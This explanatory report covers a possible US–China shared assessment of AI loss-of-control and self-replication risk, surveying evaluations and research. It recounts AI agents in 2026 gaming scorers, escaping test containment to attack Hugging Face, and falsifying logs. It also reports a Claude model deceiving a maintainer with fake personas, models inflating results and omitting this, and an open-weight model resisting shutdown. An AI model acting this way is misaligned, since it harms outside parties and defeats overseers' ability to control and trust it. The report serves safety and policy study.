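# Shared US–China Assessment of AI Loss-of-Control and Autonomous Replication Risk

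## What is a shared assessment of loss of control?

A shared assessment of loss of control is an arrangement in which the United States and China test advanced AI models for signs that the models could escape human control, and each country gives some weight to the other's findings. It could be limited to exchanging information about test methods, or it could extend to letting foreign inspectors examine unreleased models. As of early December 2026, neither government had announced a joint evaluation of any model. The closest thing to a plan was a remark on 10 November by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

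The assessment concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability at a given time. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) attributes most global AI advancement to the United States and China together, so an arrangement between them would cover most of the field.

### Three related dangers

Loss of control is when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, to run its servers. An engineer orders the agent to stop, but it has already changed the administrators' passwords to prevent interruptions to its work, and the engineers cannot get back in.

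Definitions differ over how bad things must get before the term applies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a useful reference because its steering committee included Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. It reserves the term for systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, sets a similar bar, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a lower one. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, the code covers the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The case of the locked-out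 engineers would meet the European definition but might not meet the Singapore one if they could still cut the power. Two governments using different definitions could therefore agree on everything a model did in a test and still disagree on whether it was a loss of control.

The Singapore document also includes cases in which people passively hand over control by giving AI systems more and more economic and political influence. Testing a single model would not detect this. Proposals for joint testing concern active loss of control, in which a system undermines the measures meant to contain it.

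Autonomous replication is one way to lose control of an AI system. The system makes a working copy of itself and keeps the copy running without human help. For example, an agent with access to a cloud-computing account might copy its own weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model) to a rented server, start the copy there, and pay the bill with money it has earned online. Its owner could switch off the original but would have no control over the copy.

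Autonomous AI research means an AI system carries out AI research and development with little or no human direction. A developer might give a system a large block of computing time and an instruction to build a better model. Some days later, the system has run hundreds of experiments of its own design and trained a successor that no person has examined closely. Nothing has escaped, and the developer approved every step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still says that automating AI research could accelerate loss of control. The concern is that models would improve faster than people could check them.

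### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Testers separate what a model can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity). According to the Singapore document, the capabilities that matter for loss of control include planning and acting independently, evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, mounting cyberattacks and doing AI research. Propensity here means how often, and why, a model uses these capabilities against its overseers.

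Active loss of control requires capability, propensity and opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of a model's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the systems it interacts with are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure has chances to replicate that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) instead divides loss of control into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, and breaks these down into 13 measurable aspects. Motive here is close to propensity. Evasion of monitoring is a separate category, presumably because a model that is good at it can distort measurements of the other two.

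Capability and propensity require different tests. To measure capability, testers explicitly ask the model to do the dangerous task in a sealed environment and try hard to help it succeed, using better prompts, better tools and repeated attempts. This is called elicitation. A model may fail only because the testers did not try hard enough, so the result is a lower bound on its ability. To measure propensity, testers give the model an unrelated task in a situation where escaping or deceiving would be useful, and count how often it does so unprompted. This works only if the model does not realise that the situation is staged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, concluded that its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment, because the model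 so often remarked that it might be in a test.

Findings about propensity are also less durable than findings about capability, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and retrain it to behave differently. If the released model is able to copy itself, most retrained versions will be too, but a finding that it never tries to may not hold for them.

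### Evaluations and the people who run them

An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capability or propensity. To evaluate autonomous replication, testers might build a simulated cloud network with no outside connection. They would give the model tools, a budget and a goal, and divide the job into stages: obtain computing power, copy the weights, start the copy, and keep it running when someone tries to delete it. They would run each stage many times and record how often the model succeeds.

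Each of those choices affects the score, and a larger budget or better tools can turn a fail into a pass. The Singapore document therefore calls for evaluators to record the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the criteria for success, and the assumptions used to infer risk from observed behaviour. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led report with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, likewise describes how the same model can get different verdicts under different risk categories, benchmarks and adversarial tests. The report disclaims any official standing, but its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

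Developers run most evaluations of their own models. They have the most access and the clearest conflict of interest, and they keep much of what they learn proprietary. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify and report, and that the EU code requires companies to assess the risk. Government institutes also test models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work. China presents a network of institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), as CAISI's counterpart abroad. Independent organisations such as Apollo also test models, usually with the developer's permission. Neither they nor foreign governments need permission to test open-weight models.

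### Five degrees of sharing

The two countries could share this work to very different extents. The table runs from the least demanding arrangement to the most demanding.

| Degree | What the two sides do | What each must reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods | Tell each other how they design, run and score tests | Test designs, and perhaps some elicitation techniques |
| Running the same tests separately | Agree on a test, then run it at home on their own models | The whole test, plus any results they choose to release |
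| Recognising each other's results | Accept the other side's findings because both follow agreed methods | The results, and enough about the model, tools and effort to make them credible |
| Testing one model together | Put staff from both countries to work on the same model | Working methods in full, and access to the model unless it is open-weight |
| Inspecting unreleased models | Admit the other side's testers to models still inside a developer | That the model exists, what it can do, and something of the security around it |

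Bessent's remark described exchanging methods, which carries more risk than it seems to. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that elicitation techniques can improve a model as well as test it. Telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A good numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives a rival that wants the ability a way to measure its progress. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in writing down practices that both sides already know, or in building benchmarks together.

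Something like separate testing with common methods is already happening without any agreement between governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have become more similar to American and British ones and use shared methods. Common software helps, and Bucknall and colleagues think evaluation software mostly avoids the risks that come with the methods themselves. The weak point is keeping the test secret, because once both sides have the questions, a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores become a poor measure of risk.

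Mutual recognition requires less access than joint testing because each country can keep foreigners away from its models. The World Internet Conference report nevertheless proposes starting with exchanges of method and joint evaluations, and only then would countries "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". This order makes sense if trust is harder to obtain than access. A government that relies on a rival's report about a model it has never examined must place a lot of trust in the rival's testers, and it may want to watch them work first.

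The American and British AI safety institutes set a precedent for joint testing between allies when they tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. Joint testing is harder between rivals because each team may need privileged access to the model and to the other's test systems, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a participant could compromise either. Using an open-weight model avoids the problem of access to the model, since both sides can download it, but they would still see each other's elicitation skills.

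Inspection of unreleased models is the only degree of shared assessment that covers autonomous AI research where it would begin, inside a company and before the public knows the system exists. It also most closely resembles arms control and has the same side effects. An inspector who enters a data centre to check one claim can also learn about its hardware and security.

### Why rivals might share, and why they might not

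Borders would not stop an AI system that copied itself from server to server, and neither the US nor China could remove it from machines in the other country. Bucknall and colleagues list risks that no single state can manage as a common reason for rivals to cooperate on strategic technology, and they give self-replication as an example. A state that found a reliable way to prevent it might benefit from giving the method to a competitor, as long as the method revealed nothing sensitive. The Singapore document adds a commercial reason. A few conspicuous accidents in any country could frighten the public worldwide, which would hurt companies in both the US and China.

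A shared assessment might also make each country more likely to believe the other's warnings. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Washington is unsure of China's aims, while an opinion piece in Chinese state media has accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Given this distrust, Beijing can see an American warning about a dangerous model as an attempt to slow Chinese companies down, and Washington can be just as suspicious of a Chinese warning. A result would be harder to dismiss if testers from both countries had produced it together or could each reproduce it. Before the September 2026 summit, Bessent was asking for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The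 two countries don't have to be friends to cooperate. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes "mutual interest, not mutual trust" as the basis of a long-running unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security.

One argument against a shared assessment is that a test for danger also measures strength. Loss-of-control evaluations test whether a model can hack, acquire computing power, avoid detection and do AI research, all of which an intelligence service would like to know. From the scores, a rival could learn what it has to match or how far ahead it is. Bessent has warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that sees the contest that way will count almost any disclosure as a loss. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour cooperation in general, consider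 evaluation a harder area for it than common protocols or research on verification, though they add that this is no reason to avoid it.

The strength of the objection depends on what the two sides would test. It is weak for open-weight models, because anyone can already measure their abilities. It is probably weaker for tests of propensity than for tests of capability, since knowing how often a model resists shutdown does not help anyone build a better model. It is strongest for unreleased models, which are also the models each government knows least about and has the most reason to worry about.

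## What have tests and incidents shown so far?

Outside China, the public evidence about loss of control comes from structured tests and, since the summer of 2026, from incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems or attacked real people's software. All of the incidents happened while developers or government testers were measuring hacking ability. Neither the companies nor the outside investigators report in their summaries that a model copied itself.

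### Replication, stage by stage

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a replication test called RepliBench in 2025. It has four stages: getting money or computing power, getting the model's weights, running a copy elsewhere, and keeping it running.

The difficulty of each stage depends on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on protected servers, so such a model would have to get past the company's security before it could copy itself. An open-weight model with internet access could download its own weights, as anyone can, so the second stage is trivial for it. Its main obstacles are paying for specialised chips and avoiding discovery.

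Testing the stages separately shows where a model gets stuck, but the scores are not a probability of escape. If any failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds 80% of the time at each of the four stages would complete the whole sequence only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). But repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success. A model with a 1% chance of completing the sequence would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent attempts. Developers now run agents by the thousand, so a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring.

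The models that UK AISI tested for RepliBench are several generations old, so their scores are out of date. Chinese groups have also run replication experiments. For the newest American models, the 2026 incidents give more recent evidence about some of the stages.

### Can models do AI research on their own?

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on long tasks with a figure called the time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon will usually manage a task that takes a person 20 minutes and usually fail one that takes a week. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours, and the model may finish a two-hour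 task much faster than a person would.

The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, if two governments took a year to negotiate a test, they would use it on models with roughly ten times the horizon of those they had in mind at the start.

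These figures come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Companies can train models on such tasks by trial and error because the computer can mark every attempt. Judgement is harder to train and measure. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless see improvement on tasks that are hard to score, and models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

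*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that came closer to autonomous AI research. A model had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 hours each on specialised AI training chips. Neither model had internet access.

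Sol did better, achieving 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%, and they think even this came from copying techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's longer report of the same title (2026).

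Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated near-identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their recorded reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the human paper even though they had probably seen it in training. They apparently had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

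This experiment used a single research problem, and the models might have done better on a different one, but another experiment had a similar outcome. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

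AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do research alone. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to the company's internal evidence. Its central estimate, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. This is compatible with Epoch's result because people at Anthropic still choose what to work on and check the models' work.

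Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. An American evaluator working with an American company's consent could therefore give the public a conclusion about autonomous AI research but not the grounds for it, and a Chinese evaluator would presumably get less access.

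### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use security flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible because the test contained mistakes, and the agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

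The agents found one another through an internal store of software packages, which they turned into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could make it pass them on tasks they could not do. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

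The timeline in OpenAI's technical report suggests that the company's response was as much a problem as its containment. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to earlier agents misusing the package store, and the people on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July after a more serious compromise, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed testing two days later. Agents then found another flaw and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

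This is the strongest evidence from the 2026 incidents that agents can defeat containment on their own. Whether it was loss of control depends on the definition. For several days OpenAI was not reliably directing the agents, which comes close to the European code's wording. But Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began its own containment a week later. There was a path to regaining control, so the incident falls short of the Singapore document's threshold.

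The agents also did things that resemble parts of replication. They ran code on an outside machine that a cloud customer had rented, and they created an account in OpenAI's package store that preserved their access. Neither OpenAI's summary of the incident nor METR's list of the agents' achievements includes an agent copying its own weights. OpenAI had launched the agents in the attack.

However, some of what the agents learned outlasted them. The agent that started the main message board briefed a later agent with the same task, and that agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. A replication test would not detect this, because no weights moved. But it creates a similar difficulty for a company trying to stop a group of agents, because shutting down one agent does not end the project it was working on.

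METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the unreleased model that drove most of the attack, and they had to use AI to read most of the transcripts. The agreed scope did not include whether the same agents would do something worse in other circumstances. One investigator, expressing a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot. That seems a fair description of what the agents did, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often similar ones will happen.

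### Claude's attacks during testing

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during hacking tests. One model had uploaded malicious software that ran on 15 systems, as Horne (2026) reports in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

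The testers in these cases had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open, so Claude did not break out of anything. The incidents are therefore evidence of Claude's propensities, but not of whether it could escape from a properly sealed system. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to conceal what they were doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's operational security and two faults in the models, which it describes as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

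The British case involved more deception. UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

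In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

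No agent tried to break out of UK AISI's test environment, so this incident is also evidence about propensity. The test instructions made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in them made the task appear to have no permitted solution, and they did not prohibit using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. But UK AISI points out that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

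In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI (2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. They replayed the incident with no connection to the real world. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

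The excuse therefore explains little of what Mythos 5 did. The experiment also shows a weakness in any test that relies on asking a model what it intends, since Mythos 5 gave the right answers and then acted against them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in this comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they had said attacking would hurt real people.

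METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In the cases described here, the agents were trying to complete a task or cheat on it, and there is no sign that they sought independence from people for its own sake. This is only partly reassuring, because agents trying only to get a passing score still got past OpenAI's controls and attacked another company.

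### Why a low score need not mean low ability

A low score on a dangerous task can result more from the test than from the model's ability. The best-known cause is poor elicitation, which includes leaving on safety filters that block the actions testers want to measure. OpenAI and UK AISI switched the filters off for this reason. Foreign testers using a closed model through its public service would normally have to leave them on.

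The Hugging Face incident suggests that testers also fail to elicit some capabilities when they score agents one at a time, as they usually do. METR concluded that the agents on the message board reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test of autonomous replication that gives a single agent a single machine may therefore underestimate what a thousand cooperating copies could do.

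The tasks themselves can be faulty. Failing an impossible task shows nothing about an agent's ability, but it lowers the agent's score unless somebody notices the mistake. Cheating can raise the score instead, if a tester counts a shortcut as a real success. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A tester who doesn't read the transcripts could miss either problem.

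Refusals also make test results ambiguous. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. A refusal is better than secret sabotage, but it prevents testers from measuring how the model would have behaved if it had done the work.

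The hardest problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not trust the results. They also found that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but more often remarked that somebody might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Models that made this remark generally did not attack. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behave better because they are better trained or because they recognise the test. If recognition is the explanation, the good behaviour might disappear outside tests.

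Suspecting a simulation doesn't always make a model more careful, however. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, for poor reasons, that the targets were simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use those assistants. A test may overstate the danger of a model that treats tests as harmless games, and understate it if the model suspects that its conduct is being examined. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously in either case, because some models also believe they are in a simulation when they are doing real work.

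Testers can look for these problems if they can see enough of the model's reasoning. In 2025 METR used AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. Such reviews depend on accurate records, and agents have begun to interfere with those. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents developed a way to make the log show one command while they ran another. METR found clear signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples it found were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts.

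## What have Chinese researchers found?

Chinese groups have tested models for signs of loss of control since at least 2024. Their best-known results are about replication in open-weight models, and some of the researchers concluded that the danger already existed.

### The Fudan experiments

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI models had made working copies of themselves without human help. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B from the American company Meta and Qwen2.5 72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. In ten attempts each, Llama succeeded five times and Qwen nine times.

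Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Llama's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, and Qwen's from about 56% to nearly 100%. But ten attempts are enough to support the paper's main claim, which was that the models could succeed at all.

Language models only produce text, so the researchers connected each one to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results. At every step, the scaffold prompted the model to explain the situation, note what it still lacked, plan three steps ahead and choose a command. The model started in a folder containing its own weights, the scaffold's code and scripts for starting both. The researchers told it to replicate itself on the same device and left it alone. They counted an attempt as a success if it ended with a running copy that had the same functions as the original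 and did not depend on it. In a preliminary version of the experiment, a model also copied itself from one machine to another over a local network.

The models had to solve problems along the way. In one run, the computer lacked the three standard tools for checking whether a network port was free, so the model wrote its own program and took about seven rounds to fix the syntax. In a failed run, the model responded to a suspected port conflict by shutting down the server it was running on, which ended the attempt. Llama sometimes made the mistake of starting a dummy server and treating it as the copy's underlying model. Neither model refused the task, but the log that Pan and colleagues published shows that the prompts included a reminder never to give up until it was finished.

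The group followed this in March 2025 with a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They gave 32 models from developers including Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek ten attempts each to copy themselves. Eleven of the models succeeded at least once.

The task was harder this time. The copy had to run in a separate container, a sealed-off compartment that behaves like a small computer, and the model had to log in to a service to get one. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list in the model's folder, so the model had to identify what was missing and install it. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. At the end, a tester sent the copy a greeting to see whether it answered.

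More capable models succeeded more often. The correlation between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, was 0.69, and no model with an average score below about 39 succeeded. But the successful models included Qwen2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer and copied itself in three of ten attempts. The count of 11 successful models may be too low, because a model that succeeds one time in ten on average would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

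### Did the models cross a red line?

Whether these results crossed a red line depends on the definition, and Pan and colleagues quote several. In a consensus statement, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists rule out any AI system that can copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul were concerned about replication without human approval or permission. Stuart Russell would forbid even failed attempts, because an attempt indicates unacceptable intent.

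The Fudan researchers told the models to copy themselves, so the main trials cannot show that a model crossed the Seoul ministers' line or Russell's, which both concern copying without permission. The trials are better evidence about the scientists' version, which concerns ability, because nobody helped the models once they had started.

However, the researchers provided a lot beforehand. The weights and start-up scripts were already in the model's folder. In the 2025 study, the prompt also contained a login name, a password and the address to use them at. The new container was on the same physical server as the original and had a suitable AI chip, which the model did not have to pay for. Of the four stages in UK AISI's RepliBench, the main trials thoroughly tested only running a copy. They hardly tested the other three: obtaining money or computing power, obtaining protected weights, and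 keeping a copy running when someone tries to remove it.

The main limitation of the Fudan experiments is that they used open-weight models. When such a model copies itself, it adds one more copy to the many that people have already downloaded. The experiments did not test whether a model could steal weights that its developer guards.

Pan and colleagues used open-weight models because only a model with access to its own weights can make an independent copy of itself. An agent running on OpenAI's o1 could copy its scaffold to another machine, but the copy would still send its queries to OpenAI's servers and would stop working if OpenAI switched the model off. They also chose models that ranked well below o1 on public leaderboards, reasoning that if weaker models could copy themselves, the risk was already serious.

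Pan and colleagues at Fudan also criticise the tests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran on their own models. The companies had reported that their models could complete only a few of the steps needed for replication. According to the Fudan group, those tests required the model to install Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, instead of a copy of itself. A model that installs Mistral has not produced something that can itself replicate. The companies had also not published enough about their scaffolds for others to repeat the tests, and the group suspects that they failed to elicit their models' full ability.

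That suspicion is reasonable, but the Fudan task may also have been easier. DeepMind's version used Google's real cloud service and OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet, while the Fudan group built a simplified login service on its own network. Some of the difference in results probably comes from the first stage.

The 2025 paper also reports that a model, Qwen2.5 72B, copied itself "without explicit instructions" and, in a separate scenario, found a way to avoid shutdown. In the first scenario, the model was instructed to keep the system operating persistently and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade. It read a notice that the old system would be permanently shut down and replaced because of its self-replication risk, and it copied itself to another server. In the shutdown scenario, which the group ran once, they prompted the model to find its own program and prevent anyone from killing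 it. The model set up a background service that restarted the program whenever someone killed it.

In both cases the researchers had asked for persistence, and the upgrade notice mentioned replication, so neither case shows a model adopting survival as a goal on its own. The first case is still a warning, because companies do tell agents to keep a service running, and an agent may take that instruction further than its operators intended.

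The two papers show that, by 2024, some freely available models could install and start a working copy of themselves on a machine they had been given. The first paper's title suggests more than that. Those models are now old, and the best open-weight models of 2026 could presumably do the same task much more easily.

### Warning lines and tests in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also develops models, tests for a wider set of dangers. The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which explains how a developer should find, measure and reduce severe risks. They released version 2.0 in July 2026.

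The framework sets red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching one. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with standard precautions. In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation. In the red zone, it should restrict or suspend development and release. Version 2.0 has specific red lines for loss of control, as well as for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and large-scale manipulation.

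*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for open-weight models, bases a model's zone on its ability, where people will use it, who or what might cause harm with it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Two countries could therefore agree on a model's test score and still put it in different zones because they judged the other factors differently.

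The laboratory published its first test results under the framework in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that no model crossed a red line. On both self-replication and scheming (pursuing hidden aims by deceiving people), most models were in the green zone and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

The report's replication test avoids the main weakness of the Fudan trials because the researchers never told the agents to copy themselves. They gave agents ordinary jobs on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run programs across many machines, and put them under pressures such as sustained heavy demand or a shortage of resources. They then watched whether an agent decided to replicate itself in response. The report presents this as a test of what triggers replication, in contrast to earlier studies, including the Fudan one, that mainly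 tested whether a model could do it.

The results are harder to interpret than the design suggests, because starting extra copies of a program is a normal response to heavy demand, and Kubernetes exists partly to make it easy. An agent that starts two more copies of itself to clear a backlog may be doing its job well. Copying becomes a concern if the agent makes more copies than the work requires, exceeds its permissions or keeps the copies running after demand falls. A good test therefore has to specify where acceptable behaviour ends.

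*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (September 2025) takes a similar approach with more than 20 agents. It divides each run into milestones and combines several measurements into a single risk score. It concludes that significant replication risks are widespread when agents work under realistic pressures. This sounds considerably worse than the mostly green results from July. The models may have changed in those two months, but the different scoring method could also explain the contrast, and the headline results alone are not enough to tell which it was.

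The laboratory updated its report in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication and what it calls uncontrolled AI R&D. It also proposes and tests ways to reduce these risks.

To assess "uncontrolled AI R&D", the Shanghai researchers studied agents that record lessons in a memory and collect new tools as they work. They looked for what they call "mis-evolution", in which these additions change the agent for the worse. Epoch AI tested autonomous research instead, by asking models to invent a training method. An agent with no good research ideas could do badly on Epoch's test and still be dangerous by the Shanghai measure. If American and Chinese testers exchanged only a rating for "AI R&D risk", they might not notice that they were rating different things.

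### Tracking risk across companies

One-off reports each use their own models and tasks, so they are a poor way to see whether risk is rising. Concordia AI set up a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to follow the same risks over time. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces the platform and its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, and describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

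The platform's stated purpose is to fill a gap left by companies' reports on their own models, which follow no common standard and which nobody independently verifies. A Chinese organisation already uses it to compare American and Chinese models by the same methods, without an agreement between the two governments. Like any outside evaluator, the organisation can examine only models that companies have released, and it presumably has to test closed models through public services with the safety filters on.

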